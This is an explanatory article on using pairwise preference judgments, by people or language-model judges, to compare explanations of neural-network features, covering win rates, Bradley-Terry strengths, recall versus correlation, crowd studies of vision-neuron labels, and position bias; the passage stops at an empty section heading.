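# Pairwise preference judgments as a measure of feature explanation quality

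## Feature explanations and how they are compared head to head

Pairwise preference judgment is a way to evaluate short texts that explain the inner parts of a neural network. A judge, either a person or a language model, reads two explanations of the same part and picks the better one. Researchers repeat this over many parts and count how often each method of writing explanations wins. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and it resembles how chatbot users vote for the better of two answers.

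### Neurons, features and their explanations

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into lists of numbers, layer by layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each of their neurons has an activation at every token.

Neural networks are hard to explain because most neurons do not respond to just one thing that a person could name. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) call this polysemanticity, meaning that a single neuron often activates for inputs with no visible connection. They attribute it to superposition, in which a network represents a vast number of concepts by spreading each one over many neurons.

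The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular response. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_N(x)·d_N

where x is the list of activations at one place in the model, each d is a fixed direction in the space of such lists, b is a constant, and training pushes almost all the weights f to zero on any one input. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its weight is the feature's activation. Few of these features are neurons under another name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, took a random subset of the features in an SAE with a million of them and searched all earlier layers for the neuron that tracked each one best. For 82% of the features, the best correlation was 0.3 or lower.

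Neurons, directions and SAE features each give a single number for each input or token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) therefore treats them all as one kind of unit, and "feature" can refer to any of them.

An explanation of a feature is a short description of what the feature responds to or does, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Many are very short. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features labelled by human experts and found that the average label had just under three words. One label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 different features.

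The writer of the explanation, the explainer, is now usually a language model. The standard method dates from 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation values, and asked for a short description. Later pipelines vary the selection. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, adds excerpts drawn with a probability proportional to their activation, so that the explainer also gets some weaker activations, and marks the activating tokens with brackets. But most of the excerpts given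 to explainers still come from the top of the activation range, so an explanation can fit those few inputs perfectly and be wrong about everything else that activates the feature.

Generating explanations has become much cheaper. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) released an open pipeline for it. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at $1,300 with one model and $8,500 with another, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. But checking explanations by hand is impractical at this scale. At one minute per explanation, a reader would need more than 5,000 hours for the neurons of GPT-2 alone, and McCann says a modern SAE usually produces between a hundred thousand and ten million features. By OpenAI's own scoring, the vast majority of explanations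 for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that accounted for most of their strongest activity. Explaining features in such numbers therefore requires some automatic way to sort good explanations from bad ones.

### A head-to-head test, step by step

One way to compare two explanations is to ask a judge which is better. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) is the fullest recent example. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into components without using activating inputs, and each component is tied to a cluster of related words. A language model describes each component, then condenses the descriptions into one text of at most about 50 words. The researchers tested whether these texts beat two other kinds of explanation, both of which start from the neuron's top-activating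 inputs. They used 150 random neurons from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model.

In each comparison, the judge, Google's model Gemini-3-Flash, sees one passage on which the neuron activates, with activation values in brackets after the tokens where they are high. The two candidate explanations follow, labeled Description A and Description B, with no indication of their sources. The judge's task is to decide which one more accurately identifies the pattern behind the highlighted activations. The prompt includes instructions to judge by accuracy, not length. A description that covers several themes should win if at least one of them fits the passage, and the judge should not penalize it for the others.

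The judge answers A, B or TIE and gives a one-sentence reason. TIE is for descriptions that are "equally accurate (or equally inaccurate)". To guard against a preference for whichever description comes first, Avrahamy and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped. They declared a winner only when both runs agreed and otherwise recorded a tie. To check the judge, three graduate students worked through 50 comparisons without knowing which method had produced which description, and Gemini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace one of them.

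The last step is to count how often each method's explanations win. On passages with moderate activation, ranked 100 to 500 for each neuron, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons against the stronger of the two published methods. On the highest-activating passages, it was nearly tied with the other published method.

Other versions change the judge or the number of texts. Five of the researchers in Lee and colleagues' study did the judging themselves. Without knowing the source of each explanation, they looked at a neuron's activations, rated five explanations from 1 to 5, and picked the best. With five options, a method no better than the others should win a fifth of the time. Larger sets of texts can also be compared two at a time. *EvalAssist* (2025), a general tool for using language models as judges, compares all N(N−1)/2 pairs of N texts, or ten pairs for five texts, and ranks the texts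 by win rate.

This procedure is easy to confuse with a matching test, in which the judge picks from several options and one is known to be correct. Avrahamy and colleagues use a matching test elsewhere in the same paper. A model sees a passage and five descriptions, four of them taken from other neurons, and has to pick the one that belongs to the right neuron. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a judge reads one explanation and picks, from three sets of model outputs, the set produced by turning that feature up. In a head-to-head comparison, the judge's verdict is itself the measurement, and checking whether it is correct requires other evidence.

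### Win rates, ties and the Bradley-Terry model

A win rate is the share of comparisons that one explainer's texts win, and it depends on how ties are counted. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, B wins 20 and 20 are ties, A's win rate is 60% if ties count as non-wins, 70% if they count as half a win, and 75% if they are dropped. Avrahamy and colleagues write in their abstract that their descriptions do better "by 2–3×". This figure is one side's win rate divided by the other's, so it leaves out the ties. They count a comparison as a tie if the judge rated the texts equal or if its verdict changed when the order of the texts changed.

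The number of ties depends heavily on how the question is asked. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which studied language-model answers in general, not feature explanations, found that a judge scoring answers one at a time used only about 20 distinct values, so 66.5% of comparisons were tied. When asked directly which of two answers was better, the judge tied on 3.9% of 7,000 matched pairs, and its choices improved. Direct comparison is attractive because it draws out small differences that a coarse scale hides, but it also means that a judge will nearly always pick a winner.

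Sampling error is the next thing to watch. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of a win rate p over n comparisons is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Two equally good explainers could easily end up with win rates of 55% and 45% by chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

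Verdicts are also often not independent. Comparisons on different passages for the same neuron test the same two explanations, so their verdicts tend to be correlated. If 200 comparisons consist of 20 neurons with ten passages each, and verdicts on the same neuron have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the standard error rises from 3.5 points to about 8.3. The number of features in a study therefore matters more than the number of verdicts.

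Where more than two explainers compete, researchers can fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant a positive strength s and sets

P(A beats B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an explainer with twice the strength of another should win two comparisons in three. If A is twice as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C, then A is four times as strong as C and should beat it 80% of the time. If C instead wins most comparisons against A, no set of strengths will fit, which is a sign that judges are not ranking the texts on a single scale. With only two explainers, the model adds nothing to the win rate, because the ratio of strengths is just the odds of winning. A 65% win rate without ties, for example, is a ratio of about 1.9. *DSArena* (2026) has people vote on data analyses by AI agents. It fits one Bradley-Terry ranking to the human votes and another to each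 model judge's votes on the same 500 comparisons, then checks how well the rankings agree.

Unlike an average win rate, the model does correct for the choice of opponents. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) shows the size of the effect in a test similar to the one for feature explanations. A model judge saw a summary of a text and two lists of features, and picked the list that described the text more completely. Over 20,000 trials among five kinds of list, one kind won 87.9% of its comparisons on average, but only 79.7% against lists that picked out features by their peak activation on single tokens. Removing the weaker opponents would therefore lower its average even if the lists themselves stayed the same. The peak-activation lists came first on another task, matching a list to its text among ten candidates, with 95.0% correct, so the lists judged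 more complete were not the best at identifying their texts.

### A win is a win over something

Neither the win rate nor the Bradley-Terry strength has a zero point. Multiplying every strength by ten, for example, leaves every predicted probability the same. So these measures can rank explainers, but they can't show whether the best one is any good. If both explanations of a feature are false, one still wins unless the judge notices and declares a tie.

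Avrahamy and colleagues give an example in which the judge compared two descriptions of a neuron against a passage of C++ code that looks up a host name. The ROTATE description starts with sleep, rest and dreaming, goes on to returning, bursting and hanging, and ends with code that filters arrays. The rival description lists sleep, snoring, waking up, and some pronouns and function words. The judge chose ROTATE, which is defensible under the rules of the prompt because one of its many themes mentions code. But nobody who had read only the winning description would have expected the neuron to fire on that passage, so the verdict shows only that it was the better of two poor accounts.

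In the study by Lee and colleagues, judges both rated the explanations and picked the best, so the two measures can be compared. One of the five prompts, which highlights the activating tokens, won 17.92% of the choices both when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations and when GPT-4 did, although its average rating rose from 4.05 to 4.27. The original OpenAI prompt's rating rose much further, from 3.49 to 4.37, but with GPT-4 it still won only 20.42% of the choices because its competitors had also become good. With 240 judgments, the standard error of a one-fifth share is about 2.6 percentage points, so all five GPT-4 results are compatible with chance. Five excellent explanations or five useless ones could produce the same pattern of choices, so the ratings are needed to distinguish the two cases.

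### How common the method is

Research on language models rarely compares feature explanations head to head. The most common measure is the predictive score, which measures how well someone can predict a feature's activations from the explanation alone. Feldhus and Kopf's table of studies by evaluation type lists eleven that correlate predicted with true activations and one, by Lee and colleagues, that uses preference. Lee and colleagues also reported predictive scores. Human evaluation of any kind is uncommon, which Feldhus and Kopf attribute to its cost, the difficulty of saying what a polysemantic unit "does", and a habit of writing for experts who are debugging a model.

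Work from late 2026 also uses tests that can score an explanation without comparing it to another. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each write descriptions of features, and each then uses the other's descriptions to predict where the features will activate. *SAE-Audit* (2026) names features in a system that predicts clinical trial results. It tests whether a second model can use a feature's name to pick out the passages that activate it, how well predicted activations correlate with real ones, and whether new passages written from the name activate the feature.

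Studies that ask people to choose the best description are more common in research on vision models, where crowd workers can look at a feature's top images and pick a caption. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) report as their headline result that people were more than twice as likely to choose their method's label as the best than to choose the strongest competitor's. *CoSy* (2024), which proposes an automatic score for vision explanations, describes the same kind of study and warns that the usual set-up can mislead.

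*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the OpenAI researchers worried an explanation might predict a neuron's behavior well but make no sense to humans, so they confirmed that people preferred the explanations with higher predictive scores. It also describes a test of MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on vision models. MAIA's developers built artificial neurons with known functions, and human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an older method and slightly preferred them to explanations by humans.

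Few papers have as their main result a language model's choice between two explanations of the same feature. The clearest case is the paper by Avrahamy and colleagues, which relies on head-to-head comparisons to evaluate its finished descriptions of whole neurons. Its other evidence, including tests that remove a component of a neuron and measure what changes, concerns the components. The researchers had also used such comparisons earlier, on 20 neurons and with an older Gemini model as judge, to choose among four ways of assembling the descriptions. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a language model also chooses between two explanations of a vision model's behaviour, and the paper reports the preference rate. However, that judge is given the true explanation and decides which candidate is closer to it, which is much easier and is possible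 only when the researchers have built the behaviour into the model themselves.

### What the method takes for granted

Judges' preference for certain explanations shows that those explanations are better only if four premises hold. A larger sample makes the win rate more precise but cannot establish any of these premises.

1. The judge sees enough of the feature's behaviour to decide between the two texts.
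2. The verdict does not depend on presentation, such as the order of the texts, their length or their style.
3. The judge can tell a true explanation from a false one.
4. What judges prefer is what the users of explanations need.

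## What the judge is shown

The first premise is that the judge sees enough of a feature's behaviour to choose between two explanations of it. In most studies of vision models, the judge sees only the handful of images that activate the feature most, out of a test set of tens of thousands. These images can confirm that an explanation fits the feature's strongest responses, but they don't show its weaker responses, or images that match the explanation without activating the feature.

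### Recall, precision and correlation

Suppose a feature counts as active on an input when its activation is above some threshold, such as the top 5%, and suppose each input either contains the concept named in the explanation or does not. Two fractions then describe how well the explanation fits:

recall = (active inputs with the concept) / (all active inputs)

precision = (active inputs with the concept) / (all inputs with the concept)

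An explanation that is too narrow has low recall because it misses much of what activates the feature. One that is too broad has low precision because it covers many inputs that do not activate the feature. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept, rather than treating the explanation as a prediction of the feature.

Correlation needs no threshold for the activations. It compares the activation a with the presence of the concept c across all inputs:

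r = mean of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (s_a · s_c)

where ā and c̄ are the averages of a and c, and s_a and s_c are their standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means that the presence of the concept predicts the activation perfectly. An explanation that is too narrow lowers the correlation, and so does one that is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the usual crowd study as a formula and found that it equals recall. Raters look at a feature's top inputs and say whether the explanation fits them, so the result is the share of active inputs that contain the concept, counting only the top few as active. Nobody has to label the other inputs, but the result would be the same whatever they contained. Asking which of two explanations fits the top inputs better therefore compares only their recall.

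### An example with dogs

A neuron might respond equally to all 1,000 dog pictures in a set of 50,000 images and to nothing else, yet the ten top-ranked pictures shown to the judge could all be golden retrievers. This could happen if the software broke ties by file order and the files were sorted by breed. Golden retrievers would also fill the list if the neuron responded even slightly more to them than to other dogs. A random draw from the dog pictures would almost never produce such a set.

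| Explanation | Images with the concept | Fit to the ten shown | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "golden retriever" | 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| "dog" | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The correlations follow from the shares of images. For "animal", 2% of the images activate the neuron, 20% show an animal and 2% do both, so

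r = (0.02 − 0.02 × 0.20) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.29

The explanation "golden retriever" fits the ten images only because they are a poor sample of the images that activate the neuron. Ten dog pictures picked at random would almost certainly include another breed. But "animal" would still fit if the judge looked at all 1,000 dogs, because every dog is an animal. To see that "animal" is too broad, the judge needs images on which the neuron is inactive. Of the 49,000 such images, 9,000 show other animals, so a random ten would include at least one other animal about 87% of the time.

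Smaller errors are harder to catch this way. Suppose the explanation were "dogs and their wild relatives", and the set contained 1,000 pictures of wolves and foxes. The correlation would be 0.70, but ten random inactive images would include a wolf or fox only about 19% of the time.

Forcing a choice can make the problem worse. The ten pictures support all three explanations equally, but people asked for the best description of ten golden retrievers will probably pick "golden retriever" because it is the most specific one that fits. The test would then rank a wrong explanation above the right one.

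Text gives a judge more evidence than pictures do, because a passage contains many tokens on which the neuron is inactive. If the neuron responds to only one noun in a passage full of them, the description "nouns" is doubtful. How much this evidence counts depends on the judge's instructions. Avrahamy and colleagues' rule that one fitting theme is enough is fair for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But it also removes the penalty for being too broad, because each extra theme gives a description another chance to fit the next passage and doesn't count against it otherwise.

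### Two sanity checks

Recall alone may not be enough. To find out which measures are, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them by taking the correct concept for a neuron and corrupting that concept's labels in two ways.

The missing labels test switches each positive label to negative with a probability of one half. The concept then covers about half as many inputs, like an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the concept covers about twice as many, like an explanation that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A drop counts if the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a measure's score must drop for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

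The table gives results on real neurons for eight of the measures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and contain the concept, divided by the number that do at least one of these. AUC is a standard measure of how well one quantity separates two groups.

| Measure | Neurons with a drop, missing labels | Neurons with a drop, extra labels | Passes overall |
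|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve were the only other measures that passed. Recall scored zero on the extra labels test because adding positive labels cannot turn a match into a miss, and so cannot lower recall for any neuron.

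Most of the other failures occur because features are rarely active. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the neuron agree. In the dog example, "golden retriever" has an accuracy of 98.2%, and an explanation that matches no image has 98%, because the neuron is inactive on 98% of the images. The problem is worse for rarer features, and SAEs are designed to have features that activate rarely.

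Mixing top inputs with random ones helps less than one might expect. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a sample of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, following OpenAI's original scoring method. In the dog example, about five of the 25 random images would show animals. If none of those is a dog, "animal" has a correlation of 0.82 on the 50 images, compared with 0.29 on the full set. If the top images are all golden retrievers, "golden retriever" has a correlation of 1.00. Correlation is a sound measure, but on a sample with so many top inputs it behaves much like recall.

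The researchers describe the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. Because random labels are an artificial kind of mistake, they repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. In a separate check, they used neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They paired every neuron with every candidate explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairs outscored the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation scored highest, with an average of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for precision and 0.67 for recall.

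Common failures of explanations fit the same two types. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things and the explanation names only one, the explanation is too narrow. If a neuron responds only to birds in flight and the explanation is "birds", it is too broad. Every top image will then show a bird, and a judge who sees only those images has to notice unprompted that all the birds are flying.

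### Two crowd studies of the same method

Two crowd studies of a method called Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) give the clearest sign that what the judge is shown matters in practice. Bai and colleagues designed DnD to write fuller descriptions than earlier methods, many of which pick a word from a fixed list. A captioning model first describes the images that activate a neuron most, including crops around the most active regions. GPT-3.5 Turbo then condenses the captions into five candidate explanations. An image generator makes ten pictures for each candidate, and DnD runs them through the network and picks a winner, partly by how strongly the pictures activate the neuron. This last step roughly checks precision, but it can only choose among candidates that came from the top images.

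In the crowd study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a neuron's top ten images and four descriptions, one from each of four methods. They rated each description from 1 to 5 on whether it accurately described most of the images, then chose the best match. The main test used 200 neurons from each of four layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with three workers per neuron.

Workers chose DnD's description 50.89% of the time. CLIP-Dissect, which picks the concept from a list that best matches the neuron's activations, came second with 23.11%, and the other two methods had about 13% each. DnD's average rating was 4.15, against 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, DnD's lead was larger, at 54.67% to 19.39%.

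The crowd workers preferred DnD's descriptions of these images by a margin too large for sampling error to explain. A more serious concern is that Bai and colleagues discarded every response in which the worker's choice of best description was not among the ones that worker rated highest, which left 1,744 of the 2,400 responses for ResNet-50. But if the discarded choices were random, adding them back would still leave DnD ahead by about 44% to 24%.

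The choice of images is harder to dismiss. Bai and colleagues used the images that DnD's own procedure ranked highest, so workers checked the descriptions against the same kind of evidence that DnD had used to write them. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for writing and evaluating explanations, because a description can fit the examples it was written from and no others. Bai and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They ranked images by average activation across the picture, as CLIP-Dissect does, and note that ranking by peak activation would probably have suited MILAN, one of the other two methods, better. They think no set of images would suit all four methods.

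In the second study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each worker sees one explanation and 15 images and selects the images that contain the concept. Workers don't compare explanations or learn which images activate the neuron. The researchers then use the workers' labels and the neuron's activations to estimate the correlation between the two over the whole test set. Three of the researchers had also worked on DnD, so they had no obvious reason to want it to do badly.

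Labelling all 50,000 images three times for one explanation would cost about $600, so the researchers used a sample. A plain random sample would often miss rare concepts. In the dog example, 180 random images would include no golden retriever about 70% of the time. The researchers therefore favoured images likely to matter for the correlation, mainly those with high activation that also seem to contain the concept according to SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. On average, one draw in five came at random from the whole set. To correct the bias this sampling would introduce into the estimate, they weighted each label in proportion to p/q, where p is the image's probability under plain random sampling and q is its probability under their scheme.

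Workers also make mistakes, at an estimated rate of about 23%. A single worker with that error rate who checked the whole set for "golden retriever" would label about 11,500 images wrongly and correctly identify only 77 of the 100 real ones. The researchers therefore had three workers label each image and combined their answers using Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, three votes in favour raise the probability to about 66%. Two votes out of three raise it only to about 15%, although a simple majority vote would count the concept as present. In the main version, the prior for each image comes from SigLIP.

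Together, these steps cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The researchers could then test five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks for $2,160. These are the average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.112 |
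| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

DnD, which workers had preferred to CLIP-Dissect by more than two to one, now comes last on average. The winner, Linear Explanations, can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it had to use a single concept. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, it probably won because it was the only one of the five methods built to explain the whole range of activations. The researchers say DnD and MAIA did not beat simpler methods because both concentrate on the top inputs, which makes their explanations too specific, and because the quality of their explanations varies more from neuron to neuron.

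The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to help choose its concepts, and the prior for combining the workers' votes also came from SigLIP, which could favour Linear Explanations. With a uniform prior, so that the result depends only on the workers' votes, Linear Explanations still comes first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant on either network. DnD and CLIP-Dissect are then nearly level on ResNet-50, at 0.101 and 0.102. DnD's large lead on ResNet-50 therefore seems to disappear when the test covers all inputs, but it is less clear whether DnD falls behind.

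The scores also depend on the details of the study. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used two workers per image and 90 images per neuron. Its average scores, combining results from both kinds of prior, were 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.120 for DnD. The same averages in the 2026 version are about 0.122 and 0.095. Linear Explanations came first and CLIP-Dissect second in both versions, so the ranking of the top two methods is more reliable than the scores.

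### Why the two studies are not a clean comparison

The two studies did not use the same descriptions, so we can't conclude that the same descriptions won on ten images and lost on all of them. Bai and colleagues averaged over four layers of ResNet-50, from early layers that respond to colours and textures to late ones that respond to objects. The later study used only the last of these layers. It also replaced ResNet-18 with ViT-B-16, which has a different architecture, and DnD did worst on that network.

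The later study also changed the language model inside DnD, using Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo to save money. The researchers argue that this did no harm because Bai and colleagues had found that an older Llama model did at least as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But that test covered only 26 neurons in the final layer, and the older Llama model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on two of three measures of similarity to the right answer. Only DnD and CLIP-Dissect appeared in both studies, and a method's share of first choices depends on which other methods it is compared with.

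A clean test would use one set of descriptions, with one group of workers choosing between them on top images and another group labeling images from the whole range. Without such a test, the change in what workers saw is a likely but unproven cause of the reversal.

Other evidence supports the later ranking. The researchers also used the explanations to look for neurons that could detect new classes of image. For each class, they took the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation picked out that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Linear Explanations scored 0.787, CLIP-Dissect 0.763 and DnD 0.697, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The order was the same on two larger sets of classes, although some of the gaps were small.

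The first study also makes explanations look better than the second does. Workers in the first study gave DnD an average of 4.15 out of 5. In the second, even the best method averaged only about 0.2, less than the 0.29 that the label "animal" scored for the dog neuron. Some of the shortfall comes from labelling mistakes, and some from neurons that no short text could describe well, such as one in ResNet-50 that responds to both trains and invertebrates. But a judge shown only the ten top images would miss this problem too if all ten happened to show trains.

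### A case where the two kinds of test agree

Preferences sometimes agree with broader tests. Lee and colleagues tested their five prompts by simulation, a form of predictive score, and by their own blind choices. They made these choices themselves because they considered the task too hard for crowd workers.

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the Summary prompt came first on both tests. This prompt, which gives the plain text of each excerpt followed by a list of the most activating tokens, won 32.5% of the choices, where chance would be 20%, and had the best simulation score, an average correlation of 0.212. OpenAI's original prompt, which lists every token with its activation, came last on both, with 14.2% of the choices and a simulation score of 0.172. The two rankings differed only in the order of third and fourth place.

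With GPT-4 as the explainer, neither the judge's choices nor the simulation scores, which ranged from 0.168 to 0.175, showed a clear winner. This agreement is some evidence against a strong bias toward one prompt's style, because a judge with that bias might have kept choosing that prompt's explanations after the difference in accuracy disappeared.

One likely reason for the agreement is that all five prompts gave the explainer the same top excerpts and differed only in layout. A better layout helped GPT-3.5 find the pattern, but it was unlikely to make an explanation more accurate on those excerpts and less accurate elsewhere. DnD and Linear Explanations do differ in where they are accurate, because DnD works from the top images and Linear Explanations works from the whole range of activations.

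The choice of neurons may also have raised the agreement. For the human test, Lee and colleagues used only neurons that OpenAI's explanations had already described fairly well, with a simulation score above 0.35. OpenAI's explanations came from top excerpts, so these neurons' top excerpts are a decent guide to the rest of their behaviour. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about the much larger number of low-scoring neurons. Still, it suggests that choices based on top inputs are reasonably safe for comparing explainers that work from the same evidence, and least safe when the explainers draw on different parts of the activation range.

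### One feature at a time

Showing the judge more inputs would not solve every problem, because some faults appear only when several features are viewed together. In what McCann calls descriptive collision, many features share the same description. The label "plural nouns" could fairly describe each of the 101 features that share it in McCann's study, and win a head-to-head comparison for every one. But a user could not learn from it which of the 101 will respond to "geese", or why the model has so many.

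Bai and colleagues found a more extreme case when they applied DnD to a network that classifies satellite images. In the last of the four layers they studied, 41.65% of the neurons had labels about fishing. Removing these neurons left the network's accuracy unchanged in every class. Another 29.74% had labels about pink or purple, and removing those cut accuracy from 95% to 24%. A judge looking at one "fishing" neuron at a time might have found nothing wrong with its label. The problem becomes apparent from the number of neurons with such labels. Perhaps many of them hardly respond to anything, so similar images end up at the top of every list.

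An uninformative label can even score well. Bai and colleagues also compared explanations with descriptions that people had written for neurons in another network, scoring them by similarity of meaning. Labelling every neuron "depictions" beat DnD, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN on average, on all three similarity measures. People often described the same neuron differently, so the vaguest word was the closest to all their descriptions. A judge choosing between explanations would probably prefer a more specific one to "depictions", but this only helps when a competing explanation is more specific. If both explainers write "plural nouns", the judge can only declare a tie.

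Matching tests are better at exposing descriptions that fit more than one feature, but the result depends on which other features are included. Descriptions of four random features will usually be easy to rule out. Using the four most similar features instead would show whether the description distinguishes its own feature from them.

The other fault is in the features themselves, and can arise when an SAE divides a concept badly. Suppose one feature responds to every dog except golden retrievers, and a second responds only to golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the narrow feature has taken over some of the cases the broad one would otherwise cover. Both features seem easy to explain when each is judged alone. The top images for the first are all dogs, so the judge prefers "dog" as its explanation, and it prefers "golden retriever" for the second.

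Even a test on all inputs would barely detect the fault. In the dog example, "dog" has a correlation of 0.95 with the first feature, and "golden retriever" has one of 1.00 with the second. But anyone who used the first feature to detect dogs would miss all 100 golden retrievers. The gap is easy to see when both features' activations on the same dog pictures are shown side by side, but a judge who sees one feature at a time doesn't get that comparison.

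## The order in which explanations are presented

The second premise is that the verdict does not depend on how the explanations are presented. The simplest test is to swap their order. A judge that prefers "legal clauses" to "formal documents" when "legal clauses" comes first should still prefer it when it comes second. Language models often fail this test. A judge that tends to favour a text because of its position in the prompt has position bias.

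### Position bias and random inconsistency

A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so a changed verdict does not prove position bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. That figure combines position bias with random inconsistency, because the order of the answers also varied at random between runs.

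*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives a clearer case of random inconsistency. Its two judges ran at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness from a model's output, but some verdicts still changed from run to run. The same chatbot still won overall in all ten runs, in either presentation order, but it was clearly the stronger of the two, so the test could have missed a small position bias.

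A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased by position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated its verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but its win rate for one position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

Researchers measure position bias by presenting each pair of explanations in both orders. If the same explanation wins both times, the order didn't change the verdict. The flip rate is the share of pairs where the same position wins both times, so the verdict changes with the order.

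Random inconsistency also causes flips, but it divides them evenly between the two positions. Suppose an unbiased judge picks text A with probability p on every call. Its flip rate is 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, this is 18% of pairs, with the judge choosing the first position both times in 9% and the second position both times in the other 9%. A large gap between these two rates is therefore better evidence of bias than the flip rate alone.

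### A worked example

Suppose a judge picks the first explanation regardless of content in 30% of cases, and otherwise prefers explainer A's text 60% of the time. A's win rate is then:

- A always first: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%
- A always second: 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%
- each order half the time: (72% + 42%)/2 = 57%

The order alone can turn a clear win for A into a loss. Balancing the orders removes the false advantage, but 30% of the verdicts still contain no information about the explanations. These verdicts split evenly and pull the result towards 50%. If b is the share of such verdicts and p is A's win rate in the rest, the balanced win rate is

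(1 − b)p + b/2

Suppose a judge picks whichever explanation is shown first in a fraction b = 0.30 of comparisons, and otherwise prefers explanation A 60% of the time. A then wins 72% of comparisons when shown first and 42% when shown second, or 57% overall if both orders are used equally often. A's lead over 50% shrinks from ten points to seven, so a study would need about twice as many comparisons to detect it. If the study reports the win rate for each order, a reader can recover the original 60%. The difference between 72% and 42% gives b, and (0.57 − b/2)/(1 − b) = (0.57 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.60. This works only if the judge is equally likely to choose by position for every pair, which is rarely true.

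### The MT-Bench study

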